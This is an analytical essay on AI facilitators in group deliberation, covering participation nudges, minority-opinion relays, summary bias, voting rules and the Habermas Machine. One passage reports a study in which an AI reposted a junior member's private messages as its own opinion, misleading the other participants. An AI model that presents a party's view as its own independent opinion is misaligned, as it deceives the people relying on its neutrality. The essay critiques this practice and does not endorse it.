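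Yet only 23% of the groups the AI helped chose the best city, against 31% of the groups with no help, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The main problem was how groups used the facts. If each group the AI helped had added up the advantages and disadvantages its members mentioned, 63% would have chosen the best city. Groups' choices depended more on facts about the city everyone had favoured at the start. A facilitator could likewise bring the tenants' evidence into the discussion without affecting the result.

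A survey wouldn't have revealed the problem, because participants with and without a facilitator reported about the same influence over the decision. Participants' feelings were an equally poor guide in the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues.

The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain why only one of them improved decisions:

- Starting opinions. In the Microsoft task, each member's information pointed to the same wrong city, so the whole group began in agreement. In the hiring task, each member's information favoured a different candidate, so one person started with the right answer and faced no majority.
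- Disagreement. The hiring facilitator argued against an early consensus. The Microsoft one encouraged people to share and kept track of the pros and cons.
- The scoring rule. The hiring groups knew they had to count "exceptional" ratings, while the others had to judge for themselves how much each fact mattered.
- The facilitator's knowledge. The public hiring facilitator knew who had information on which topic. The Microsoft one had no information about the task.

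The hiring experiment also used a newer model, smaller groups and more flexible timing. Neither team varied these features one at a time. Córdova and colleagues suggest that their facilitator's design explains the different results, but the starting opinions seem at least as likely to explain them. If so, the panel of five has more in common with the Microsoft groups, since four of its members agree before anyone speaks. The 100 units also have no correct division for better-informed parties to discover.

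### Quiet people are not always weak

Both of these facilitators treated silence as a sign that somebody needed encouragement. In the redevelopment talks, the city's lawyer may say little because delay does the city little harm, while a tenant may describe her leaking ceiling at length and never say how much money she wants. A facilitator that invited whoever had said the fewest words to speak would be following an impartial rule, but it would call on the lawyer and do nothing to equalise their power.

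Strictly equal speaking time can also be unfair. In the DemNext paper *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) criticise Stanford University's online platform for giving each member of a small group the same amount of time and stopping them when they have used it. They point out that skilled speakers can do more with less time, that some people listen for most of a session before they are ready to speak, and that a personal story can take a while to tell. One facilitator they consulted worried that a rigid time limit could make some people anxious or silence them. These are good arguments against strictly equal time, but having no limits usually benefits the most practised speaker. A facilitator could instead limit the length of each turn and let people choose how often they speak.

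An invitation to speak can also embarrass the person who receives it. Some participants in the Microsoft experiment were glad that the AI reminded them to contribute, but one felt pressured and wrote that it "singled me out". A tenant in a discussion with her landlords has more to fear from unwanted attention than that participant, who was in a ten-minute chat with strangers.

Private prompts avoid the embarrassment of public ones. Stanford's platform and another called Frankly can send them to people who haven't spoken for a while. Córdova and colleagues mention earlier research in which private nudges worked better than public ones. But the city can't tell whether the facilitator has privately asked a tenant "would you like to add anything?" or told them to "ask for more". The facilitator could publish its rule for sending prompts in advance and let both sides read the prompts afterwards,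 while keeping the replies confidential. It could also ask people before the session how they would like to be invited to speak.

### An AI that argues for the minority

Some people keep quiet because disagreeing is dangerous, and inviting them to speak doesn't make it safer. Lee (2025), in *Amplifying Minority Voices*, proposed a system for such cases in which a member with an unpopular view messages the AI privately, and the AI rewords the message and posts it as its own opinion.

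Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, began with a simpler version that took no private messages. About every eight messages, the AI questioned the view that was winning. The researchers put 48 people in groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to decide whom to promote and which contractor to hire. They briefed the seniors to value stability and the juniors to value bold results, so that the junior would usually disagree. They also told the groups that the seniors would decide whether the junior got a bonus, although everyone received the same pay.

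Both seniors and juniors were more satisfied with the discussion and its result when the AI gave counterarguments. The juniors' psychological safety (how free they felt to disagree) rose slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

The researchers then tested the private channel with 24 groups (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026, *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*). Each group had one discussion without AI and one with it. The AI posted its own counterarguments in every group, and in half of them it also relayed the junior's messages. In the groups where the AI only posted counterarguments, the juniors' safety scores exactly match those in the earlier paper, so the two papers evidently share 12 groups and their results are not independent.

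| Juniors' average rating, from 1 to 7 | No AI | AI's own counterarguments | Counterarguments plus private relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Feeling marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfaction with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

The relay made juniors feel less safe, the opposite of what the researchers expected. In interviews, seniors admitted to disregarding the AI. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it," said one. A junior had no personal stake in a counterargument the AI had thought up, but when seniors ignored a message it relayed for her, she watched the group dismiss her own view and could not defend it as hers without revealing that she had sent it. Juniors also had to wait for the AI's next turn before their point appeared, and one complained that it came out too formal.

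The first study in *AI-Powered Discussion Facilitation* showed people identical facilitator messages labelled as either AI or human, and they rated the "AI" as less warm and less competent. This is another reason why passing a junior's opinion off as an AI's may reduce the weight others give it.

Neither version gave juniors much power over the result, since about 80% of the final decisions matched what the seniors wanted. The evidence is also thin, because only 12 juniors used each version, all the participants were Korean, and the hierarchy was a role-play. Lee and colleagues still think a relay might be worthwhile in organisations that punish dissent severely. They suggest letting the sender edit and approve the wording and choose when the message appears.

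The relay also misled the seniors. They did not know that the private channel existed, so they assumed every message from the AI was its own, when some came from a party to the argument. A facilitator that does this not only gives one side more help to take part but also presents that side's point as an independent view, which belongs at the fourth degree of intervention. A label such as "a member asked me to raise this" would remove the deception, but in a group with one junior, everyone would know who had asked. Anonymity is more realistic in a tenants' association with dozens of members.

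In *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee and Lee (2026) conclude that protecting people's anonymity does not ensure that the group hears them. They also warn that dominant members may rebut the AI's messages to strengthen their own position.

The AI's own counterarguments are easier to defend. The AI challenges whichever view is winning, so on the panel of five it would question the four who want to close the street, and it would question the lone member if he won the others over. However, it may raise objections that he doesn't hold, or raise his badly, and the majority may then believe they have answered him. Lee and colleagues propose requiring everyone to write a short reply to a counterargument before the group votes. This would leave a record of how people answered the objection, though it can't make them take it seriously.

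### Preparing people to speak

A lot of help can come before the session, when nobody is watching. The simplest kind is information in a form people can use. Chwalisz and colleagues suggest using AI to turn dense briefing papers into podcasts, videos and images. They also describe a 40-person citizens' assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette, Luxembourg, that deliberated in seven languages. Dembrane's software gave each participant an end-of-day summary in their own language, which a human facilitator had reviewed. Such help only removes barriers, and the city would have little reason to object if it received the same material.

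Coaching goes further. Chwalisz and colleagues distinguish between AI that strengthens people's own abilities and AI that does the work for them. A private prompt asking a tenant which experience lies behind her opinion does the first, and a model that writes her statement does the second. The distinction makes sense for a citizens' assembly, which exists partly to give people practice in democracy, but it is less convincing for a negotiation over roofs. The city's planner has colleagues to draft his statements, and a tenant who writes poorly in the city's language may care more about getting the repairs than about improving her writing.

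They also criticise software that softens harsh language before it reaches the other side. This objection applies to negotiations too. Softening the tenants' language would hide how close they are to giving up on the talks, which the other party ought to know. Grillo made a similar complaint about mediators who discouraged anger.

Coaching turns into advocacy quite easily. A tenant remains in charge of her case if the facilitator asks her what the repairs would cost, but the facilitator has taken a side if it advises her to demand 50 units. A facilitator that coaches her may also learn in private what she would settle for, and then have to treat her and the city even-handedly in the joint session. It would be better to give the coaching to a separate assistant that shares no memory with the facilitator, and to offer the city one as well. The 2025 family mediation standards likewise leave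 advocacy for a party without a lawyer to someone other than the mediator.

The best evidence on using AI to prepare people for deliberation comes from *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three discussed a public policy, such as whether police should use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, each person spent seven minutes on one of three activities. Some chatted with an AI that asked about their view, what they knew and what they were only assuming, and how an opponent might reason. The researchers told the AI to stay neutral and not to press anyone to change their mind. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

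A language model then scored every relevant message in the discussions for qualities such as how well people justified their opinions and how they treated counterarguments. Groups that had prepared with the AI scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the video groups, so about 62% of them did better than the median video group. They scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the groups that had reflected in writing. In groups whose members disagreed at the start, the gain over the video groups was 0.38, while in groups without opposing views, preparing with the AI made no clear difference.

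These effects are modest but useful for seven minutes' work. However, the same model, Google's Gemma 4, both talked to the participants and scored their discussions, so its scores may favor habits it had encouraged. The researchers compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages. Agreement was good, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out.

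The AI raised scores across the whole range, from the poorest contributors to the best, while writing alone seemed to help mainly those who would have done well anyway. A convener who asks people to "think about the issue beforehand" might therefore widen the gap between confident and hesitant speakers, while an AI that asks questions might avoid this. But if the city's officials and the tenants all used the AI, both sides would probably argue better and the gap could remain. Everyone in a group prepared the same way in this experiment, so it is still unknown what happens when only the weaker side gets help.

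A private conversation with an AI could also steer people's opinions, but Li and colleagues found little sign of this. From start to finish, opinions moved by an average of 0.73 points on a seven-point scale among people who used the AI and 0.79 among those who watched the video, and the direction did not differ between the groups. The AI users did more of their rethinking before the discussion began.

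### How the voting rule changes who speaks

A convener can also change who speaks by changing how the group decides. In *Gender Inequality in Deliberative Participation*, Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker (2012) formed five-person groups containing zero to five women and randomly assigned each group to decide by majority or unanimously. The groups discussed the fairest way to redistribute money that their members would earn later in the session.

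In most groups, women spoke for less than three quarters as long as men. The gap disappeared in groups with a few women that decided unanimously, and in groups with many women that decided by majority. Karpowitz and colleagues argue that a majority can ignore anyone whose vote it doesn't need, so people who expect to be ignored have little reason to speak. Unanimous rule lets any member block a decision, so the group has to hear everyone.

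In *Gender Inequality in Deliberation*, Mendelberg, Karpowitz and Oliphant studied how people interrupted each other. When a few women deliberated under majority rule, the interruptions they received were negative on balance, and both they and others then saw them as less influential. With a unanimous rule or more women, the balance became positive. An AI facilitator that only counted words would miss this, because it couldn't tell a supportive interruption ("yes, and the roof too") from a dismissive one ("that's not the point").

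A unanimity rule protects people who are outnumbered, whether or not they are weak in other ways. According to Karpowitz and colleagues, it also makes outnumbered men speak more, which widens the gap in groups where most members are women. On the panel of five, it would help the lone member even if he owned the biggest shop on the street. It would also give him a veto, which he could use to get what he wants, because the street stays open to cars if the panel can't agree. Unanimity may also pressure a minority to go along with the group.

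A more moderate rule would keep the majority vote but delay it until the four can state the lone member's reasons to his satisfaction. This would give the majority some of the same incentive to listen, but the delay would need a time limit so that he couldn't block the vote by rejecting every attempt. An AI facilitator could easily run this step, but it is unclear whether the rule would work as well as a real veto.

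### Pretending to be weak

If a facilitator gives extra help to the weaker party, both parties have a reason to look weak. The city's planner could stay silent until the facilitator invites him to speak, or claim that he can't follow the tenants' figures and needs more time. A member of the majority could pose as a dissenter when sending messages through a private relay. Lee and colleagues warn that a majority could use anonymity to reinforce its dominance. The experiments so far barely tested this risk, because participants had little reason to pretend. The hiring groups shared a goal and a bonus, and Lee and colleagues assigned the junior role themselves.

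The risk that people will fake a need depends on the kind of help. Hardly anyone would gain by faking a need for a translation or a plain-language guide to the budget, because these are worth little to someone who already understands the original. But almost anyone would like extra speaking time, a well-drafted proposal or an AI that argues their side. A facilitator could therefore give translations and explanations to whoever asks, and make the more valuable help depend on facts that the other side can check, such as whether a party has a lawyer or paid staff.

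Such facts don't cover every kind of weakness. A tenant who fears that the city will end her lease if she complains may be unable to prove it, and asking her to explain the fear in front of the city would put her at greater risk. Before the talks, she needs a confidential conversation with someone who doesn't report to the city, even though some people will abuse that option.

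## How summaries and restated proposals shift decisions

A tenant who does speak up still depends on how the facilitator reports her words. Both sides will hear regular recaps of where they stand during the talks, and the council will probably read a two-page summary. Whoever writes these has to choose which points to include, order them, merge similar remarks, name the result and decide what to repeat.

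### Three accurate summaries of one discussion

Suppose the panel of five has spent an hour on whether to close the shopping street. Four members want to close it to cars for good. Most of them mention safety and cleaner air, and one adds that trade rose in a nearby town after a similar closure. The fifth worries about deliveries and about customers who can't walk far, and suggests trying it at weekends first. The facilitator could write any of these summaries without including anything false:

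| Rule | Summary |
|---|---|
| Space in proportion to numbers | Four of the five members want to close the street to cars for good. They expect safer crossings and cleaner air, and one pointed out that trade rose in a nearby town after a similar closure. One member is concerned about deliveries and access. |
| Equal space for each position | One view is that closing the street to cars would make it safer, clean the air and bring in trade. The other is that closure would hurt deliveries and less mobile customers, so a weekend trial should come first. |
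| Minority first | The panel has not settled how shops would get deliveries or how less mobile customers would reach them. One member proposes a weekend trial to find out. The other four want to close the street for good, mainly for safety and cleaner air. |

The proportional summary omits the weekend trial, which may be the only proposal that both sides could accept. A council that reads the equal-space version can't tell that the panel split four to one. When the summary starts with the minority view, one person's worry looks like a question the whole panel failed to answer, and the other four look hasty.

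A facilitator that treats every person alike would choose the proportional version. *WARP* (2026), a paper on summarising community opinions, uses a strict form of this standard, instructing a model that grades summaries to count it as misleading to give a 10% minority the same weight as a 70% majority, even with good intentions. A facilitator that treats every position alike would prefer equal space, because having four supporters does not make a reason better. An equalising facilitator would put the minority first, because the four have had most of the speaking time and can win the vote anyway.

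Any of these rules can be impartial if the facilitator would also apply it when four members opposed closure and one favoured it. But equal space and minority-first are both forms of the fourth degree of intervention, which gives unequal weight to content. The facilitator can avoid much of the conflict by reporting the count separately from the reasons, with one line for the four-to-one split and then the best case for each side at whatever length it needs.

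How a summary merges and names views is harder to notice than how much space it gives them. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, had four language models sort 1,260 public comments on an American rule about what food shops must stock to accept food benefits. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with average accuracy between 93% and 96%. Yet one model sorted the comments into 137 themes on average and another into 237, and changing the model made more difference than rewording the prompt. When the researchers supplied a list of 17 themes written by experts, the deepest disagreements between models disappeared, but only because the list didn't allow them. A city that gave its facilitator a list of approved themes would get similarly consistent results for the same reason.

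Rewording can even reverse a person's position. In one test in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026), a model rewrote people's texts about abortion and a program classified the new versions. It labelled 16.64% of the texts originally against abortion as in favour, but only 1.69% of those originally in favour as against. Classification errors may explain some of these reversals. Changes of tone are probably more common than changes of side. For example, a summary could plausibly turn a tenant's account of a winter under a leaking roof into "concerns about building maintenance". *Whose Story Gets Told?* (2026) found that models summarising people's life stories made events sound more positive than the tellers had, and also found differences by race and gender.

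### The charity experiment

The best evidence that a facilitator's recaps can change how people divide money comes from the charity experiment by Parisi and colleagues, in which 879 participants helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. In each of three rounds, the members of a three-person group each privately split a budget among three of the charities, discussed it together by text for five minutes, and then privately split it again. Groups that agreed more closely had more influence on the final payout.

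The first study, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini under the same short prompt. The second, with 675 people, used only Gemini and tested two facilitation strategies against having no facilitator. The summarising facilitator recapped views and pointed out common ground. The "principles" facilitator looked for six kinds of problems, such as uneven participation or agreement without reasons, and usually responded with a question. Both were prompted to stay neutral and introduce no ideas of their own.

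| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rise in agreement score (0 to 100) | 28.9 | 31.8 | 26.4 |
| Global Fund for Women's share, compared with no facilitator | – | 3.8 points lower | 5.5 points lower |
| Messages from the three members | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of turns (variance within the group) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

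Neither strategy had a statistically significant effect on agreement, which had little room to improve because the typical group without a facilitator finished with a perfect score. But the facilitators changed what some groups agreed on, and the Global Fund for Women received less money under both strategies. In the first study, Gemini's groups gave unusually large shares to an animal welfare charity.

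After reading transcripts, the researchers suggested that facilitators tend to restate the splits people propose, including unusual ones, and that this makes a passing suggestion look like a serious option. They also found larger shifts for charities where groups without a facilitator varied most, which fits this explanation.

One transcript shows how this might happen. A participant in one of Gemini's groups had given 40% to each of two animal charities and 20% to housing for orphans. Another had given the orphans nothing but added "I can definitely change". Gemini repeated both splits. When the first participant said that 50% for each animal charity would be fine too, Gemini asked the others to confirm that split. In under three minutes, the group had agreed to give the orphans nothing. The group might have reached the same decision anyway, and Gemini did ask whether anyone wanted to argue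 for giving the orphans a small share.

A facilitator can also restate a proposal wrongly. In a group facilitated by GPT-5 mini, one member wanted 20% to go to a rainforest charity, 40% to children and 40% to aid for Sudan. Late in the discussion, this person typed the numbers in a different order, then added "20 for rainforest". The model still counted this as 40% for the rainforest. Four seconds before the discussion timer ran out, it averaged the wrong numbers into a joint proposal of 21% for the rainforest, 34% for children and 45% for Sudan. With the right numbers, the rainforest would have had about 14% and Sudan about 52%.

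Restating may not be the whole explanation. The Global Fund for Women lost more under the principles facilitator, which wrote a third fewer words than the summariser and mostly asked people to check their agreement or give reasons. Perhaps some causes are harder to defend in a five-minute chat. If so, asking for reasons could steer a group as much as a recap does, and a ban on restating numbers would solve only part of the problem.

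The researchers did not plan the steering analysis in advance, so it is exploratory. Nine charities and two strategies gave them 18 chances to find a difference, but the reported p-value (below 0.001) is low enough to remain significant after correcting for that. They also had no human facilitator for comparison, so we can't tell whether a person would have steered less. The human facilitators in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* did not significantly change their groups' decisions, but their groups' task had a right answer, unlike dividing a charity budget.

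The charity groups also had a reason to accept any number that everyone could see, because agreement increased their influence. The city has no such reason, but the tenants might if they fear the talks will collapse, so a restated number could move them more than it moves the city. The tenants also tend to tell stories rather than give figures as the planner does. If the planner says "20 units for repairs" and the tenants describe their ceilings, a facilitator that faithfully restates every proposal will keep repeating the city's number, because it is the only one.

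### Feeling included

Most participants in the second study preferred having a facilitator, especially those who cared most about where the money went. When explaining their choice, 90 of those who preferred the summariser and 106 of those who preferred the principles facilitator mentioned inclusivity, saying, for example, that it "made sure everyone was heard".

Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion", because turns were about as unequal as before. The principles facilitator invited quiet members 251 times, with almost no effect on inequality. The three members also wrote slightly fewer messages with a facilitator than without one. In the first study, Gemini and GPT-5 mini wrote roughly five times as many words as the three people combined, yet participants preferred them to the terser Claude.

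"Illusion" may be a little strong, because turn counts measure only who spoke, and a person whose single message appears in the recap has some reason to feel included. But participants rated themselves no more heard in rounds with a facilitator than in rounds without one. They praised inclusivity mainly when explaining a preference they had already stated.

Other experiments suggest that steering can be small. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) describes two studies with 894 people and an AI facilitator told to stay neutral on politically contested motions. In both, people moved towards the motion by an average of 0.15 points on a five-point scale, and the discussion itself may account for some of that shift. The facilitator worked from a readable rulebook and cited the rules behind each decision, so outsiders could at least look for the cause of a shift.

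### Human moderators who take a side

People can also steer groups with very little effort. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) studied a real decision at Yale University, where 107 students voted on the requirements for their own course. The students first talked in 24 small groups, each moderated by a graduate student, and didn't know they were in an experiment. Some moderators stayed neutral. Others read out three short scripted statements in favour of one option and nodded or shook their heads as students spoke.

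With neutral moderators, 17% of students voted for one long paper and one short one, and the rest for three short papers. When the moderator argued for the long paper, support for it rose by about 20 percentage points. In a second discussion, about exams, support for the popular option fell by about 20 points when the moderator opposed it. Arguing for an already popular option had a smaller and less certain effect, since few students were left to persuade. Some moderators had complained that the script left them powerless.

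These moderators gave arguments as well as opinions, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. It also doesn't show what a subtle bias in a summary would do, because listeners could tell which side the moderator was on. Moderators can do far more outside the classroom. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, Spada watched some moderators in the participatory budgeting council warn people that their projects would get no money if they criticised the city government. Macartan Humphreys and colleagues found in 2006 that differences between moderators accounted for more than a third of the variation in what groups concluded in a national consultation in São Tomé and Príncipe.

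Spada and Vreeland also tested a rule to equalise participation. In some groups, everyone had to have a chance to speak before anyone spoke twice, and each turn had a time limit. In the first discussion, this raised support for the unpopular option by about 17 points, whatever the moderator did. The impartial rule therefore helped the minority almost as much as a moderator who openly argued for its view. The rule is promising but unproven, as the effect did not appear in the second discussion, possibly because hardly anyone there held the minority view.

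Recommendations for limiting moderators' influence include warning participants about it, assigning moderators at random and pairing moderators with opposing views. Random assignment works because different people's biases partly cancel out. If the same AI model moderates every group, its biases add up instead, so a convener would have to use several different models to get the same protection.

### What language models leave out

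Several research teams have measured whose views models leave out of summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models. For the part about minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 written opinions each on American tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. They scored how well each summary captured each person's opinion, from 0 to 1.

People who believed that most Americans disagreed with them scored lower than everyone else, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. Opinions that a program identified as having unusual content also scored lower, by 0.03 and 0.04. When the researchers picked people at random, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002. A gap of a few hundredths is not trivial on this kind of measure, because even the best and worst of the 18 models are no more than about 0.1 apart.

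The people who felt outnumbered were hardly ever the people with unusual views. Those who felt outnumbered often held fairly common views but expressed them hesitantly, with phrases such as "I'm not sure". Those with unusual views, such as a person who thought tariffs help restart conversations about race, often didn't realise their views were unusual. A facilitator that tries to protect minorities by looking for rare arguments would therefore miss a hesitant tenant with a common complaint.

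A short summary of 1,000 opinions has to leave something out, and a defender of proportional summaries could argue that it should be the rare views. That argument is fair for unusual content but weak for hesitant people who hold common views. The scores also came from a small model that the researchers trained on human ratings. It matched those ratings much better than ordinary language models did, but the correlation was still only about 0.48.

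*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) looked at named speakers instead. Five models summarised 50 European Parliament debates. A separate model then tried to identify each speaker's position from the summary alone, and the researchers compared the result with the original speech. If the model couldn't recover a position, the summary had probably left it out or obscured it.

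The summaries tended to represent people who spoke in the middle of a debate least well. Two smaller models left many of them out entirely, while GPT-5 showed the least bias of this kind. Speakers of languages with less text online were represented less well than English speakers, even when the model worked from the Parliament's official translations. Several models also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than other parties, mostly by leaving out less of what they said.

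Instructing the model to "give equal attention to all speakers" had no significant effect on its bias against speeches in the middle of the speaking order. The researchers then had the model summarise each speech separately under fixed headings (issue, position, argument, proposal), combine the results by heading, and write the final text from those. This greatly reduced the effect of speaking order but did not remove the differences between languages or parties.

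The study of 18 models found no meaningful effect of order, probably because it used short, separate opinions and checked whether a summary captured an idea. The parliamentary study instead used long speeches and checked who got credit for an idea, and the redevelopment talks look more like those debates. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may lose less.

A summary can also nearly omit a whole topic. In a test of auditing methods, *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) found that people's calls for better traffic flow barely appeared in the summary. One alternative is to publish a selection of participants' own statements, which needs a formal rule for choosing them.

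Skewed summaries matter less if readers check the originals, but many won't, and they may not notice how the summary affects their views. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025), 2,004 people saw mock search results on disputed health topics. One-sided AI summaries moved their attitudes towards the summary's position by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Placing the summary at the top of the page moved attitudes somewhat more than placing it in the middle, but made no clear difference to which policies people supported. *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) found that shoppers said they preferred customers' reviews to AI summaries but often underestimated how much the summaries had influenced them. Councillors reading about roofs may be more careful than shoppers, but it would be sensible to show them some of the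 tenants' own words before the summary.

### Source links, corrections and minority statements

In *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy), Beth Simone Noveck argues that governments using AI to listen to the public should preserve disagreement, let readers trace a summary back to its evidence, and let the people it describes contest it. Each of these practices has drawbacks, some of which burden the weaker side.

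Source links are the easiest to build. A facilitator can link every claim in a summary to the messages that support it. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (2026) describes a dashboard that timestamps each audience response and ties it to a moment in a live discussion. Links make invented or distorted claims easy to catch, but they don't reveal omissions, because a missing point has no claim to click on. The software also needs links from messages to the summary, so that a tenant can open her own message and see where it was used, if anywhere. Links can also expose people. A tenant who fears for her lease may not want the city to trace a complaint to her, so she should be able to choose a link that shows her words without her name.

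Giving people the right to correct the summary deals with omissions better, because they notice when their own point is missing. They also add ideas that no model would. Najera's team asked one person and four models to label 40 comments, then let them revise after seeing other labels. The person's revisions often introduced ideas that none of the models had produced.

Corrections take time, though, and the city has more of it than the tenants. Its lawyer can review a draft line by line during working hours, while a tenant glances at it on the bus. If anyone could edit anything, the right to correct would increase the city's influence over the record. A safer rule lets each person correct only the account of their own position and lists disputed facts separately, with both versions shown. The step-by-step method from the European Parliament study would make this fairly quick, because each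 speaker could approve a few lines summarizing their own speech before the model combined them. Someone should read the lines aloud to the tenants or translate them where needed.

Recaps during the talks need a faster version. Designers could bar the facilitator from restating anyone's number until that person has confirmed it, and from putting a joint proposal to the group in the last few minutes. Either rule would probably have caught the rainforest mistake. The facilitator could also list every proposal together each time, with a blank line for a side that hasn't named a figure, so that the city's 20 units wouldn't appear alone. These changes would make the discussion slower and more mechanical, and people in the charity experiment already complained about interruptions.

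A separate minority statement avoids the problem of paraphrase. The fifth panel member writes his own paragraph about the weekend trial, and the facilitator attaches it unedited for the council to read. The vote count appears beside it, so the council can see how many people agree with him. But guaranteeing him a statement may make both sides less willing to compromise, since the four can stop trying to answer him and he can stop looking for terms they would accept. A consultation with thousands of people would also produce more statements than anyone could read, so the organisers would need to set a minimum number of signatures for each one. A low minimum favours small organised groups, but a high one excludes people like him.

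## How opinions are combined into a group statement

A minority statement shows the council where the panel disagreed, but not what all five members could accept. Many conveners want one text that everyone can sign, and a program can write dozens of drafts of it in seconds. Choosing between the drafts requires a rule, which can favour the majority or the minority even if every draft is accurate.

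Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine is the best-documented program of this kind. Its experiments ran in 2023 on Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, so its prose is a poor guide to what AI can write now. Its method matters more, because later systems have adopted parts of it or tried to fix it.

### The Habermas Machine step by step

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the program with 5,734 people in Britain, usually in groups of five. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Group members never talked to each other. The program acted as a go-between, like a mediator who meets each party alone:

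1. Each person spends five minutes writing an opinion in private.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes 16 drafts of a group statement.
3. A smaller model takes one person's opinion at a time and predicts how that person would rank the 16 drafts.
4. The program holds a simulated election with the predicted rankings and keeps the winner. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has a shortlist.
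5. The participants rank the shortlisted drafts themselves, and a second election picks the winner.
6. Each person privately criticises the winning draft. The program writes new drafts that take the critiques into account and puts them through the same elections. Finally, the participants choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Both elections use the Schulze method, which compares drafts two at a time. A draft that beats each of the others wins. Sometimes the results go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The method then compares the chains of victories linking the drafts and judges each chain by its weakest win. The researchers wanted a rule that would keep nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.

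### What the experiments found

In 75 groups, a randomly chosen member acted as mediator after some training and was promised a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and neither the human nor the machine statements went through a round of critiques. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and better at capturing the majority's view, but no more likely to include the minority's.

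Agreement within groups also rose by about eight points on average, measured as the gap between the percentages on each side of a question (an 80–20 split scores 60). In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. People in a comparison experiment who only read and rated each other's opinions did not converge. However, in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when the human mediator's statement won, so the benefit may come from having a mediator, not from AI specifically.

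The program did about as well in an online citizens' assembly of 200 people representative of the British population. After discussing prisons, 75% favoured trying to reduce the number of prisoners, up from 60%. Views on Brexit did not change. The assembly left out the expert testimony that such events normally include, and the program cannot check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may well end up agreeing on it.

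### Why the minority's views gained weight

To estimate whose opinions the statements reflected, Tessler and colleagues used another model to place each opinion and statement on a scale from "disagree" to "agree", then calculated how much the minority's opinions contributed to each statement's position. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, exactly in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the statements revised after critiques. In the revised statements, each minority member therefore counted for roughly 1.4 times as much as each majority member.

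Nobody had programmed this as a correction. The simulated elections weighted everyone's predicted ranking equally, and the training was meant to maximize approval across the whole group.

Measurement error could account for some of it. The positions the model gave to people's opinions correlated at 0.64 with those people's own ratings, which is good but far from perfect. Adding a phrase such as "although some of us have concerns" can also move a statement towards the middle of the line without being much of a concession.

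The researchers think the first statement appeals to the majority, so the minority criticises it, and the revision then incorporates those criticisms. This is the most plausible explanation. Participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time, so many people in the majority must have liked it too. In a separate experiment, revisions that used the critiques also did better than revisions by a version of the program that was not given them.

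But a program that favored whoever complained most, regardless of their reasons, could also produce the 0.36. Researchers could test the actual program for this by giving it strong and weak critiques from the same minority and checking whether only the strong ones change the statement. If weak critiques work just as well, the city's lawyer, who can spend all day objecting to a draft, would gain more from the revision round than the tenants would.

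Although the minority gained weight in the statements, opinions on average moved towards the majority's side. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds, and the minority grew in 20% to 26%.

### Four members against one

To see the effect of the voting rule, suppose the program has three drafts about the shopping street and predicts how much each of the five panel members would agree with each draft, on a scale from 1 to 10.

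| Draft | Each of the four | Lone member | Sum | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Close the street to cars for good | 9 | 1 | 37 | 6,561 | 1 |
| B. Close it, but allow morning deliveries and disabled parking | 7 | 5 | 33 | 12,005 | 5 |
| C. Try weekend closures before deciding | 4 | 8 | 24 | 2,048 | 4 |

Draft A wins under the Schulze method, which uses only rankings, because it beats each of the other two drafts by four votes to one. It also wins if the program adds the scores. But draft B wins if the program multiplies the scores or compares only the score from each draft's least satisfied member.

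All of these rules except the rankings belong to one mathematical family, which Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, used in a forerunner of the Habermas Machine. If u₁ to uₙ are the members' scores, the group's score for a draft is

W = [(u₁¹⁻ᵅ + … + uₙ¹⁻ᵅ) / n]^(1/(1−α))

The number α sets how much the rule penalises inequality. When α is 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, which ranks drafts in the same order as the sum. As α approaches 1, the ranking matches that of the product, which is Nash's bargaining formula with equal weights and every fallback set to zero. As α grows without limit, only the lowest score matters. On the panel, B ranks above A once α passes about 0.62.

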